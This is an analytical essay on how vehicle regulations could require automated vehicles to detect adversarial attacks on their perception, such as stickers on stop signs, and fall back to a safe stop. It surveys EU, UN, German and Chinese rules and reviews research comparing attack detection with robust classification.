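# Requiring vehicles to detect attacks on their perception and fall back to a safe stop

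## What the requirement asks for and the terms it uses

An automated vehicle steers and brakes according to what its sensors register, and a person who changes the road scene can make it misidentify its surroundings. Rule-makers can respond with two kinds of requirement. Under a *correct-classification requirement*, the vehicle must identify its surroundings correctly despite the manipulation. Under a *detect-and-fall-back requirement*, it must detect the manipulation and switch to a safer mode in time, usually by slowing down or stopping.

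The usual example of an attack on perception is a stop sign with stickers on it. Researchers can compute patterns that leave the sign legible to people but cause errors in a camera-based recognition system. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) reports that one method, Robust Physical Perturbations, can make a system classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Other patterns prevent the system from detecting the sign at all.

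Under a correct-classification requirement, the vehicle must recognise the stop sign despite the stickers. It then stops at the line, gives way and drives on. Under a detect-and-fall-back requirement, the vehicle does not have to identify the sign, but it must detect that something in the scene does not fit and slow down or stop before it reaches the junction.

The two responses look much the same to a bystander here, since both end in a stop. They differ when someone puts up a fake stop sign beside an open road. The correct response is to drive past, but a vehicle that falls back will stop, which may be what the attacker wanted.

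### How an altered sign reaches the brakes

*Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 study by Dede, Hamon and colleagues for two EU bodies, describes driving software as a chain of three modules. Perception turns raw sensor data into a description of the scene, including where the lanes run, which objects are pedestrians or vehicles, and which signs apply. Planning computes a path and a speed that fit this description, the route and the traffic rules. Control carries out the plan through the steering, accelerator and brakes.

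Within perception, a typical recognition network draws a box around each object in the camera image and scores every class on a fixed list. The class with the highest score becomes the object's label. Planning uses the labels without rechecking the image. If stickers on a stop sign raise the score for "speed limit" above the score for "stop", planning receives a speed limit and follows it. If the stickers prevent the network from detecting the sign at all, planning receives the same description as it would for a junction without a stop sign. An alarm therefore has to use information besides the label, such as data from another sensor, a map or earlier images.

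The sensors are not interchangeable. Cameras detect colour and texture. Lidar, which measures distances with laser light, can detect a plate on a post but not its colour. Radar measures distance and relative motion, and Dede and colleagues list it as unsuitable for static objects. Vehicles therefore rely mostly on the camera to read signs, so a person who wants to hide a sign may have to fool only one sensor.

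Every part of the vehicle still works during these attacks. The camera delivers a sharp picture and the software runs as designed, so the self-checks that would catch a dead sensor detect no fault.

### What counts as an attack

A *perception attack* is a deliberate change to the scene or to a sensor's input, made without access to the vehicle's computers, that causes the vehicle to misperceive. Breaking into the software over a network is a separate problem. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) assumes an attacker who can alter a sign but cannot reach the system that recognises it. Such an attacker may want to hide a sign, make some object pass for a sign, or have a sign misread, either as anything else or as one particular sign. Besides stickers on signs, the 2025 review lists attacks that use laser light, shadows or a sticker on the camera itself.

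Attacks that succeed on research models often fail on real cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models against three published methods of hiding signs from them. They drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, starting about 50 m from the sign. The attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker design. In the other two, they hid the stop sign from the same car model in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent reported in the original papers.

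The cars had human drivers, and the test was whether the dashboard showed the sign, so the percentages do not apply to driverless vehicles. The differences between car models matter more for drafting a rule. An average would have hidden that one model was fully exposed to two of the attacks, which is a reason to judge each vehicle type separately.

Wang and colleagues also found that three of the four models, once they had recognised a sign, kept it in memory until they had driven past it, even when it had been out of sight for a minute. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work whenever the camera might catch the sign, while an attack that plants a false sign only has to work for a moment. A rule should therefore define a successful attack by its effect on the vehicle, not on single images.

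The definition excludes failed attacks. If the camera reads the sign correctly despite the stickers, an alarm counts as false. Testers must therefore first confirm that an attack fools the vehicle's perception. They must also decide how much the attacker knows. An *adaptive attacker* knows the detector and designs the attack to avoid or trigger it, and is much harder to defend against than someone who downloads a sticker pattern and tries it out.

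### The driving system and its stopped state

The *automated driving system* (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while active. Its *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions its makers designed it for, such as certain streets, by day, without heavy snow. When an ADS cannot continue, it performs a *minimal risk manoeuvre* (MRM) to bring the vehicle to a safe stop. The *minimal risk condition* (MRC) is the stable, stopped state that the manoeuvre aims to reach.

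The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines all four terms, and an amendment of March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), leaves the definitions unchanged. The United Nations' vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), and those rules use a slightly different term, "mitigated risk condition". In this condition, according to a proposed guidance text, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should stand still with the parking brake on, perhaps in its lane, on the shoulder or in the nearest parking spot.

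These possible end states are not equally safe, and the word "minimal" is easy to misread. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, stress that an MRC is only the state with the least risk in the situation at hand, which may not be safe. Similarly, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) says that a vehicle that halts without analysing its surroundings is not performing an MRM. This is a problem during a perception attack, because the vehicle must rely on the perception it has just found reason to doubt to choose where to stop.

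*Fallback* covers more than an MRM. A vehicle may also slow down and keep driving, and the European Commission lists both temporary speed restrictions and MRMs among the strategies an ADS can use.

Work on MRMs has dealt less with how a vehicle should detect an attack. Kröger and Brettin collected nearly 30 reasons for starting an MRM, from flash ice to internal software errors. Their list includes unreliable sensor information and incorrect signalling, but it mentions malicious attacks only in connection with the traffic management system. The international standard for these manoeuvres, ISO 23793-1:2024, covers them from initiation to termination but leaves out the detection methods that trigger them, according to a summary by iTeh Standards, a standards distributor. A detect-and-fall-back requirement therefore has to cover detection as well.

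### Four outcomes

An attack may or may not be under way, and the vehicle may or may not raise an alarm. Each of these four combinations carries a different harm.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | The vehicle falls back. What remains is the risk of the stop itself and an interrupted trip. | The vehicle drives on with a wrong picture of the scene. It may enter the junction without stopping and hit someone. |
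| **No attack** | The vehicle may stop for no good reason. It can block traffic, be hit from behind or strand its passengers. | The vehicle drives normally. The requirement causes no harm, though ordinary errors of perception remain. |

The *detection rate* is the share of attacks in a stated class that raise an alarm early enough to act on. Attacks that raise an alarm later than that count as missed. The *detection delay* is the time from the start of the attack's effect to the alarm. When stickers stop the vehicle from recognising a sign, the start is not obvious, because nothing appears in the vehicle's data at that moment. It is sensible to start the clock where the vehicle would have recognised the same sign without stickers, so testers need a run with a clean sign for comparison.

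Two quantities in the lower row are easily confused. The *false alarm rate* is the number of alarms raised without an attack, per hour of driving. An *unnecessary stop* is a fallback stop made when continuing would have been safe. Dede and colleagues mention a stop sign partly covered by snow, which an ADS might ignore. An alarm at such a sign is false because there is no attack, but the stop that follows may well prevent a crash. A false alarm that clears after a moment of gentle braking leads to no stop. Passengers and other road users suffer from unnecessary stops, so it makes sense to limit those directly.

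An *induced stop* is a fallback stop that an attacker causes on purpose, to leave the vehicle standing in traffic. It belongs in the upper left of the table, where the detector appears to have worked, but the alarm triggers the stop the attacker wanted. A high detection rate does not protect against induced stops and may make them easier to cause.

The two rows also cover vastly different amounts of driving. Dede and colleagues surveyed the field in 2021 and found it limited to theoretical analysis and experiments in controlled environments. Attacks may have become more common since, but nearly all driving surely takes place without one. Even a detector that rarely errs in ordinary traffic could therefore raise many false alarms over so many hours.

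### The requirement in one sentence

With these terms in place, a drafter can write the whole requirement as a sentence with blanks:

> For attacks of class **A**, within the ODD, the vehicle raises an alarm within **T** seconds in at least **D** per cent of cases, reaches state **S**, and makes no more than **F** unnecessary stops per hour.

Every part is needed. Without F, a vehicle that raised the alarm at every junction would pass. Without D, a vehicle with no detector would pass, because it would never stop unnecessarily. Without S, a vehicle could raise the alarm and keep driving. T covers only the time up to the alarm, and braking takes more time after that, so a drafter must know how long the fallback lasts before choosing T.

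A correct-classification requirement would be shorter. For attacks of class A within the ODD, the vehicle would have to assign the right class in at least a given percentage of cases. This requirement needs neither S nor F, and it does not specify what the vehicle should do when it assigns the wrong class.

The manufacturer declares the ODD, so the drafter can take it as given. The other blanks depend on decisions the drafter has to make in roughly the following order, because earlier decisions restrict later ones.

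| Blank | What it stands for | The step that fills it |
|---|---|---|
| A | The attacks that the vehicle must notice, including how much the attacker knows | Choosing a method of detection, since each method reveals some attacks and misses others |
| S | The safer mode: a lower speed, a stop in the lane, a stop at the roadside | Choosing the fallback |
| T | The longest acceptable detection delay | Working out how much time the chosen fallback leaves |
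| F | The highest acceptable number of unnecessary stops per hour of driving | Estimating what such stops cost, then setting a limit |
| D | The lowest acceptable detection rate | Setting a limit for missed attacks, together with the limits for delay and false alarms |

F applies to ordinary driving. Induced stops need separate treatment because their number depends partly on how many people try to cause them, which an hourly limit on the vehicle cannot control. Once the blanks are filled in, tests have to show whether a given vehicle meets the requirement.

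### The example vehicle

Values for T, D and F only make sense for a particular vehicle in a particular service. One example is a driverless taxi that travels at 50 km/h and has a camera, a lidar and a radar. Its ADS reads all three sensors 10 times a second, and it can first see the stop sign from 60 m away. The taxi belongs to a fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive 10 hours a day.

The speed and the 60 m restrict the time available for an alarm and a stop, and the reading rate determines how many times the detector can read the sign in that time. Fleet size matters for F because a rate that seems negligible for one taxi can add up to many stops across a city.

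## What vehicle regulations and published proposals already ask for

In the European Union, the example taxi needs type approval, which means an authority must certify the vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. European Commission Regulation 2022/1426 sets the requirements for driverless vehicles that carry passengers in a predefined area. The Commission's March 2026 amendment added rules for automated valet parking but did not change the performance requirements in Annex II or the definitions of fault, failure and critical scenario. The 2022 wording therefore still determines whether the taxi must stop because of a sticker on a sign.

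### Events that oblige a vehicle to stop in the EU

Annex II lists four events after which the automated driving system must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, aim to perform one, or let an occupant request one. On-board and remote operators can also request one.

| Event | Point | Does a sticker on a stop sign trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| The ADS reaches the boundary of its ODD | 3.1.5 | Only if the manufacturer made unaltered signs a condition of the ODD |
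| A failure prevents the ADS from driving | 4.1.2.2 | Probably not |
| The vehicle has an accident | 2.1.5 | Only after the crash |
| An occupant requests a stop | 6.3 | Only if a passenger notices the mistake in time |

The regulation defines a fault as an "abnormal condition that can cause a failure", in hardware or software. A failure occurs when a component stops behaving as intended because of a fault. Stickers are abnormal, but they are on the sign, not in the vehicle. The recognition network can be misled by a few stickers, but this weakness is hard to call an abnormal condition because every copy of the software has it all the time. The misreading also does not prevent the ADS from driving, and the taxi continues through the junction.

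The broader term "malfunctioning behaviour", from the same list, fits the attack better. It includes unintended behaviour of a component "with respect to its design intent", and a network that labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign surely does something its designers did not intend. Point 4.1 requires the ADS to detect malfunctioning behaviour and respond to it, which, read literally, means it must detect the attack. An approval authority may well disagree, because point 4 deals with failure scenarios, which the regulation defines as failures of components. Even under the literal reading, the ADS would not have to stop, because point 4.1.2.2 requires an MRM only for failures.

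The ODD offers a more promising route. The manufacturer sets its conditions, and the ADS must detect when one of them no longer holds. The regulation lists conditions the ADS must recognise, including rain, fog, light, lane markings and the type of road. The list omits traffic signs, but it is not exhaustive. If the manufacturer declared that the taxi operates only where nobody has altered the signs, a taxi that met a sign with stickers would have left its ODD, and it would have to detect this and perform an MRM. This would in effect be a detect-and-fall-back requirement, though without values for D, T or F. Few manufacturers are likely to declare such a condition, because harmless graffiti could also end a trip.

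An altered sign also resembles a critical scenario, a category that includes "operational insufficiencies" and edge cases, such as unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability. In critical scenarios, however, the ADS has to keep performing the driving task and avoid collisions by braking or steering. If the taxi misses the stop sign, this duty helps only once the taxi detects a crossing car. The duty is also limited to "reasonably foreseeable" scenarios. Researchers have published sticker attacks for years, so a manufacturer could hardly call one unforeseeable, but the regulation does not specify whether deliberate acts by strangers count.

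Annex II comes closer to a correct-classification requirement. Point 1.2 requires the ADS to detect traffic signs and respond appropriately, and point 1.3 requires it to comply with traffic rules. Neither point makes an exception for signs with stickers or gives a success rate. The regulation's definition of operational safety covers hazards that arise without a system fault, and gives "false/missed detection" as an example. Under point 7.1, the manufacturer must show that it gave such hazards acceptable consideration during development. This requirement may lead the manufacturer to install a detector, but it does not specify what the taxi must do at the junction.

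The new rules for valet parking, a mode limited to 30 km/h, require the vehicle to go directly to an MRC after a different trigger, "recognised misuse". The rules do not define misuse, but an earlier point refers to misuse by the vehicle's occupants, so the trigger probably doesn't cover an attack such as a sticker on a pillar.

Under EU law, a vehicle that only appears to leave its operational design domain (ODD), for instance because its position is briefly inaccurate, may continue immediately once it confirms that it is still inside. The law thus already separates an alarm that clears from one that must end in a stop. A requirement for perception attacks could use the same distinction and limit how long the vehicle may take to determine which case applies.

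### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN's vehicle standards forum, WP.29, adopted global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is a template for national rules, including in countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

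Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the contracting parties on 30 July 2026. It will enter into force unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so the earliest date is the end of January 2027. It will not bind countries that have given notice that they disagree with it or do not intend to apply it yet.

The GTR takes longer to become law. In its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), the US road safety agency NHTSA explains that each signatory should start a process to adopt all or part of a GTR into national law. A signatory that finds it cannot do so must give its reasons in writing.

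Both texts require a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that the ADS is safe enough. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the approach as focused on outcomes, without fixed test procedures. In a session report on GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, similarly explains that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests and pass/fail criteria. A minimum detection rate would be a pass/fail criterion, so it would be a new kind of provision in these rules.

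The events that lead to a stop seem much the same as in the EU. In its February comments on the draft GTR, Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, described requirements for nominal, critical and failure situations, and a transition to an MRC at the boundaries of the ODD where necessary. A British discussion paper of September 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises, lists reasons for a mitigated risk condition. It names collisions, faults, remote termination, ODD exits and users who fail to take over when the ADS hands back control, but not manipulated sensors.

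A sticker on a sign would therefore have to count as a fault or an exit from the operational design domain (ODD), as in the EU. The final text of June 2026 is the one to use for a binding answer, because the responsible working party changed the fallback requirements after circulating an advance copy in April, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

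The required standard of driving may matter more than the list of triggers. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the car industry in the United States, quotes the draft GTR as requiring performance "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". Such a driver would recognise a stop sign with a few stickers on it, so an ADS that drives past one without stopping falls short of the standard, however the rules define a fault. An ADS that stops before the junction because it detects a possible problem probably meets the standard for safety, at least if the stop doesn't cause a rear-end collision, although a careful human would have given way and driven on.

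It is unclear how an authority would measure any of this. The Alliance objects that the draft does not define the human baseline or explain how to demonstrate equivalence, and it wants metrics and acceptance criteria for specific scenarios. Consumer Reports also considers the comparison insufficient without objective criteria, although it otherwise asks for stricter oversight than the industry does. One option would be to test vehicles with an altered stop sign and set a minimum detection rate and a limit on unnecessary stops.

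Anyone adding such a scenario to the UN rules should also write a provision for assessing it. According to another British paper in GlobalAutoRegs' collection, some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no specific assessment provision.

### The limit on disrupting traffic

A vehicle that stops at every suspicious sign may break another rule, paragraph 6.1.2.3 of Regulation No. 185, which deals with unreasonable disruption to traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises guidance on this paragraph that the United Kingdom proposed in April 2026. Under the proposal, a vehicle may join a motorway from a slip road, slow down for traffic lights or wait to turn across oncoming traffic, even if others have to adapt their speed.

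Drivers expect all of these manoeuvres, but they do not expect a taxi to stop on an open road because its detector flags a sign as suspect, so a drafter should not assume that the guidance protects fallback stops. Much depends on what counts as "unreasonable". A single stop at a sign that someone has altered is easy to defend, but it is harder to defend a fleet that stops at clean signs every day. The proposed guidance gives examples, whereas a drafter would need a rate of false stops.

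EU law is no more precise, since Annex II mentions avoiding disruption to traffic flow only as an example of how the ADS should adapt to its surroundings. The law does make unnecessary stops easier to count, because it requires the ADS to record the time and position of every MRM and, as appropriate, the reason. If the manufacturer recorded suspected perception attacks as a separate reason, an authority could compare the number of stops made for that reason with a limit.

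The draft GTR also requires that the driving behaviour of the ADS "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance calls this unachievable because no driving system can rule out blocked sensors or unpredictable behaviour by others. For a vehicle with an attack detector, the requirement is a reason to limit both missed attacks and false alarms, since missing a stop sign can cause a collision and so can braking hard in response to a false alarm.

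### Rules on cyber security and manipulation

Point 8.1 of the EU's Annex II requires protection from "unauthorised access" in accordance with UN Regulation No. 155, on cyber security. An attacker can mislead a vehicle's perception without such access, for example by putting stickers on a sign.

Paragraph 7.3.7 of Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to take measures that detect and prevent cyber-attacks against their vehicles and provide data for analysing them afterwards. The regulation does not define a cyber-attack, but it describes cyber security as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components. Its annex of threats mentions interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors. A laser aimed at the lidar plausibly counts as a cyber-attack, because it produces false signals inside an electronic component. A sticker on the camera is less clearly covered, and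 a sticker on a road sign even less so. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023) reports that in 2023 WP.29 adopted a supplement with better explanations and examples of spoofing, the faking of signals.

Even where Regulation No. 155 applies, detection mainly helps the manufacturer learn about an attack and fix the weakness. The regulation sets no minimum detection rate or maximum delay, and it does not require the vehicle to stop. Proposed guidance on reporting under the new ADS rules has a similar focus. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it would cover any cyber security threat to a safety-relevant electronic control unit, and a roadside sign is not such a unit.

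The EU's AI Act describes perception attacks much more directly. Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act also calls adversarial examples. Article 15(4) adds that backup or fail-safe plans can help make a system robust. Together, the two paragraphs cover both detection and fallback, but they set no numerical requirements.

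However, Article 15 does not bind vehicle manufacturers directly, because the AI Act largely exempts products covered by certain other EU laws, including Regulation 2019/2144 on the general safety of vehicles. Under Article 109, the Commission must instead take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes detailed rules for AI safety components under that regulation. Regulation 2022/1426 is one such set of rules, but the recitals of its March 2026 amendment do not mention the AI Act, and the amendment adds no duty to detect adversarial examples. A later amendment would be the obvious place to add one, and its drafters could cite Article 109 as the reason.

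German law already requires autonomous vehicles to stop in response to one kind of attack. Under Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act (StVG), a vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition (MRC) if the radio link to its remote supervisor and others breaks off or if someone gains unauthorised access to that link. Lawmakers thus accepted that outside interference can be a reason to interrupt a trip, but they did not extend the requirement to attacks on the camera.

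Section 1f covers manipulation more broadly but requires less. A manufacturer that detects manipulation of a vehicle or its electronics must immediately inform the authorities and take the necessary measures. A sticker on the taxi's camera would probably count as manipulation of the vehicle, whereas a sticker on a sign would not. The duty begins only when the manufacturer detects the manipulation, and Section 1f sets no standard for how reliably it must do so. The necessary measures need not include a stop.

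China's mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one of its triggers for a minimum risk manoeuvre is a user failing to take over from a system that needs a human as a backup. That trigger doesn't apply to driverless taxis, which have no such user.

### Standards and published proposals

Industry standards set out how manufacturers should organise their work on these risks. ISO/SAE 21434 covers the management of cyber security risks in vehicle electronics but does not prescribe particular technical solutions. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including errors caused by a model performing worse than it should. A drafter can ask for evidence that a manufacturer has followed these standards, but this would not replace limits for a particular attack.

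A third standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle is broken, such as snow on a sign, but it excludes cybersecurity threats. Stickers on a sign may go unhandled if the safety engineers regard them as an attack and the security engineers see no attack on the electronics. A requirement should name perception attacks so that one team has to take responsibility for them.

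Among public agencies, NHTSA has described the problem most clearly. Its *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022) advises manufacturers to consider the manipulation of sensor signals. Its examples include altered road signs, blinded cameras and faked lidar signals. The advice is voluntary and lets manufacturers decide how to respond. NHTSA's earlier guidance, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* (2017), is closer to a fallback rule. It says an ADS should be able to detect that it has malfunctioned, is in a degraded state or has left its ODD, and it encourages manufacturers to plan how the vehicle then reaches an MRC. The term "degraded state" could more easily cover a perception attack than the EU's definition of a failure. The guidance does not set a detection rate or a limit on false alarms.

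Eleven companies, including BMW, Intel and Baidu, proposed a similar principle in *Safety First for Automated Driving* (2019). The automated driving system (ADS) would have to determine whether it still achieves its specified performance and switch to a degraded mode if it does not. This applies whatever the cause, so it covers attacks as well as fog. But during a perception attack, the ADS may not detect that its performance has dropped. The proposal sets no minimum detection rate for attacks.

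Academic papers on detectors do give false-alarm rates, but usually for single images. In *Feature Squeezing* (2018), Xu, Evans and Qi compare a network's output for an image with its output for simplified copies of the same image. A large difference raises an alarm, and they set the threshold so that about 5 per cent of harmless images would exceed it. The example taxi reads its camera 10 times a second, or 36,000 times an hour. If each image could raise an alarm on its own, a 5 per cent rate would mean 1,800 false alarms an hour, which would make the taxi unusable. Xu and colleagues worked with collections of still images and did not suggest 5 per cent as a limit for traffic, so a drafter would need to convert the figure before using it in a rule.

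Other proposals would leave the gap open. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the Netherlands has suggested a management system for AI in vehicles that covers data, development, testing and monitoring but avoids AI test procedures for individual products. Japan wants to review the UN rules for end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. The main concerns, according to the summary, are that these systems' decisions are opaque and accidents are difficult to investigate. The review could still affect attack detection, because an end-to-end system may not produce a separate road-sign label for a detector to check.

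The public seems to want automated vehicles to perceive their surroundings well. In a Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 US adults in December 2024, 59 per cent strongly supported and another 20 per cent somewhat supported a "vision test" to check whether an automated vehicle detects and responds to people, vehicles and objects as well as a human driver. The question did not mention attacks or offer a safe stop as an alternative, so the survey does not show how people would feel about a taxi that stops when its perception is uncertain.

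None of these rules and proposals sets both a minimum detection rate and a limit on false alarms. A drafter could propose both to the UN working group, which is planning a second phase of its rules, or to NHTSA, which is collecting comments on new voluntary guidance until 31 July 2027. NHTSA's list of possible chapters includes work zones and crashworthiness, but not cyber security or manipulated sensors.

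## Whether detecting an attack is easier than classifying correctly under it

Before proposing a minimum detection rate, a drafter should know whether detecting an attack is easier than classifying correctly under it. For one common way of measuring attacks, a short proof shows that detection is easier by at most a factor of two, even though a detector does not have to find the right label, at least if computing time does not matter.

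### Turning a detector into a classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) measures an attack by the distance between the original image and the altered one, for instance the largest change to any pixel. A detector in this setting is a network that either labels an image or rejects it. It is robust to changes up to size e if it labels the original correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within distance e. A robust classifier cannot reject, so it must correctly label the original and all of those altered versions.

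Any detector that is robust to e yields a classifier that is robust to e/2. Given an image z, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on z. If it accepts z, return its label.
2. If it rejects z, search all images within distance e/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

To see that this works, let x be the original image and z an altered version at most e/2 away. If the detector accepts z, the label is correct, because z is within e of x. If it rejects z, the search must succeed, because x itself is within e/2 of z and the detector accepts x. The search may return a different image w, but by the triangle inequality

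d(x, w) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, w) ≤ e/2 + e/2 = e.

The detector is reliable up to distance e, so if it accepts w, it labels w correctly. The same argument explains why an error-correcting code that can detect two errors in a message can correct one.

Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust to perturbations of size e/2 yields a detector robust to perturbations of size e. The detector rejects an image whenever some other image within e/2 gets a different label, so it raises a false alarm on every original image where the classifier is not robust.

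The search in step 2 makes the classifier impractical. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and the search must consider every combination of small changes to them. No known method does this reliably for a deep network, and the taxi has only a tenth of a second per image. A usable detector could therefore exist even if nobody can build a usable classifier.

Tramèr argues that the result matters anyway. The classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and evidence is growing that a lack of data limits robustness more than a lack of computing power. If so, a claim of robust detection at distance e should be as surprising as a claim of robust classification at e/2.

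By this measure, most published claims look overstated. Tramèr examined 14 detectors and found that the results reported for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any known at the time. A detector from 2019, for example, had a reported accuracy of 75 per cent at distance 2.9, counting rejections of altered images as correct. The best classifier reached 30 per cent at half that distance. The 12 also include feature squeezing, which compares an image with simplified copies of it. The claims look overstated mainly because most of the evaluations used fixed attacks instead of an adaptive attacker. Stronger attacks later broke several of the detectors.

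Results for mathematically proven robustness fit the theory. On a collection of small photographs, one classifier had a proven accuracy of 39 per cent when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 4 of 255 brightness levels, and a detector had a proven accuracy of 37 per cent at 8 levels. A drafter can check a manufacturer's figures with the same comparison. If the detection rate at some attack size is far above the best classifiers' accuracy at half that size, the test attacks were probably too weak.

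### What a rejection costs

Tramèr's definition assigns no penalty to rejecting an altered image, but an older theory does. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) traces that theory to papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970, and sets the penalty at 1 for a rejection and K for a wrong label. If the best label is correct with probability p, the average penalty for answering is K(1 − p), so the network should reject whenever 1 − p is greater than 1/K. If missing a stop sign were 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the taxi should fall back whenever the chance of a wrong label exceeded 0.1 per cent.

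Agreeing on a value for K is hard, and *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes two ways to avoid needing one. A designer can fix the share of inputs the network must answer and minimise errors, or fix the acceptable risk of error and answer as many inputs as possible. A drafter who sets F, the limit on unnecessary stops, and then requires the highest achievable detection rate follows the first approach.

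The rule works only if p is accurate, and an attacker can make a network very confident in a wrong label. A taxi that is 99.95 per cent sure it sees a speed-limit sign would drive on under the rule. The taxi could instead reject images that differ strongly from its training data. This might catch the stickers, but it would also reject unusual signs that nobody has altered.

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, combine the price of rejection with an attacker. Their cost of rejecting depends on r, the size of the change. It is highest for an unaltered image and never increases as r grows, because a network should be able to see through small changes but may have no good answer to large ones. They use two cost functions:

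- A step: rejection costs 1 up to a chosen fraction of e and nothing beyond it.
- A ramp: rejection costs (1 − r/e)^t, where t determines how quickly the cost falls.

The attacker then picks whichever altered version costs the most, either through a wrong label, which costs 1, or through a rejection.

A detector can look much better if rejecting an altered image does not count as an error. Scored that way, one method for recognising handwritten digits reached 75.5 per cent accuracy against changes of up to 0.4, while rejecting only 1.82 per cent of unaltered images. But Chen and colleagues found that, for 99.3 per cent of the test images, it rejected some change of 0.02 or less, a twentieth of the permitted size. If a vehicle's detector behaved the same way, a minor alteration to almost any sign could trigger an alarm.

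Chen and colleagues also prove how much the option to reject can help. Suppose a network must label an image correctly for changes up to a·e, where a is between 0 and 1, but may reject it instead for larger changes up to e. For a task with two classes, they start from an ordinary classifier and reject every image within δe of the boundary between the classes. The error rate is then no higher than that of the original classifier against attacks of size (a + δ)e or (1 − δ)e, whichever is larger. The best choice is δ = (1 − a)/2, which makes both sizes equal to (1 + a)e/2.

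If the network may reject any altered image (a = 0), this gives e/2, the same factor of two as in Tramèr's proof. With a = 1/2 it gives 3e/4, and with a = 1 detection has no advantage. The more alterations a vehicle must classify correctly without stopping, the closer a detect-and-fall-back requirement comes to a correct-classification requirement.

### A practical link between the two tasks

Tramèr's search is too slow to use, but a newer result connects detection and correct classification without such a search. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares two defences against an attacker with limited computing power. A defence by detection must flag any input the original model gets wrong. A defence by mitigation may compute a new answer, and must either get it right or flag the input.

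For classification, a defence by detection can be turned into a defence by mitigation, and vice versa, with little extra work. Someone who has a defence by mitigation can run it next to the original model and raise an alarm when their labels differ. Only one label is correct, so the labels must differ whenever the defence is right and the original model is wrong. A manufacturer with a robust classifier can therefore easily build a detector from it, so detection should not be much harder than robust classification. This does not mean that detection is as hard as classifying every input correctly, because the mitigating system may still raise an alarm instead of answering.

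Detecting an attack can be harder than mitigating it when several answers are acceptable. An end-to-end driving system may produce a path instead of a sign label, and two different paths around a parked van can both be safe, so a disagreement between outputs is weak evidence of an attack. Gluch and Goldwasser construct an artificial task with many valid answers where mitigation is possible but detection is not, assuming that certain cryptographic tools exist.

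### Guarantees against stickers

Tramèr's proof does not cover stickers directly. Researchers usually measure a sticker by the size of the connected patch it changes, and Tramèr points out that this measure violates the triangle inequality. Two small stickers at opposite edges of a sign each change a small patch, but only a patch as wide as the sign covers both. In the proof, x may differ from z by one sticker, and z from w by another, so w can be far outside the range in which the detector is reliable.

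Counting stickers instead of measuring them makes the triangle inequality hold again. If x and z differ by one sticker, and z and w differ by one, then x and w differ by at most two. A detector robust to any two stickers of a given size therefore yields a classifier robust to one. The same argument doesn't yield a useful classifier from a detector robust to only one sticker, so detecting a single sticker may be easier than reading the sign despite it.

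Research on guaranteed defences supports this. For any sticker up to a given size, *certified detection* guarantees that either the label is right or an alarm goes off, while *certified recovery* guarantees that the label is right. Both usually use masks to blank out parts of the picture, arranged so that at least one mask covers the whole sticker, wherever it is.

To detect an attack, the network labels the picture once without a mask and once with each mask, and any difference between the labels raises an alarm. Suppose the network labels the clean picture correctly under every mask. If someone adds a sticker, one of the masks hides it, and the result is identical to the clean picture under the same mask. The network labels that version correctly, so a wrong label for the unmasked picture raises the alarm.

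Recovery must also determine which of the differing labels is correct. It takes each mask that changed the label and adds every other mask in turn. If the label stays the same, the first mask has probably removed the sticker, and the network returns that label. To guarantee the correct label, the network must label the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks, which is harder because two masks hide more of the sign. A detector would have to meet the same condition to guarantee an alarm for two stickers, so the factor of two applies here as well.

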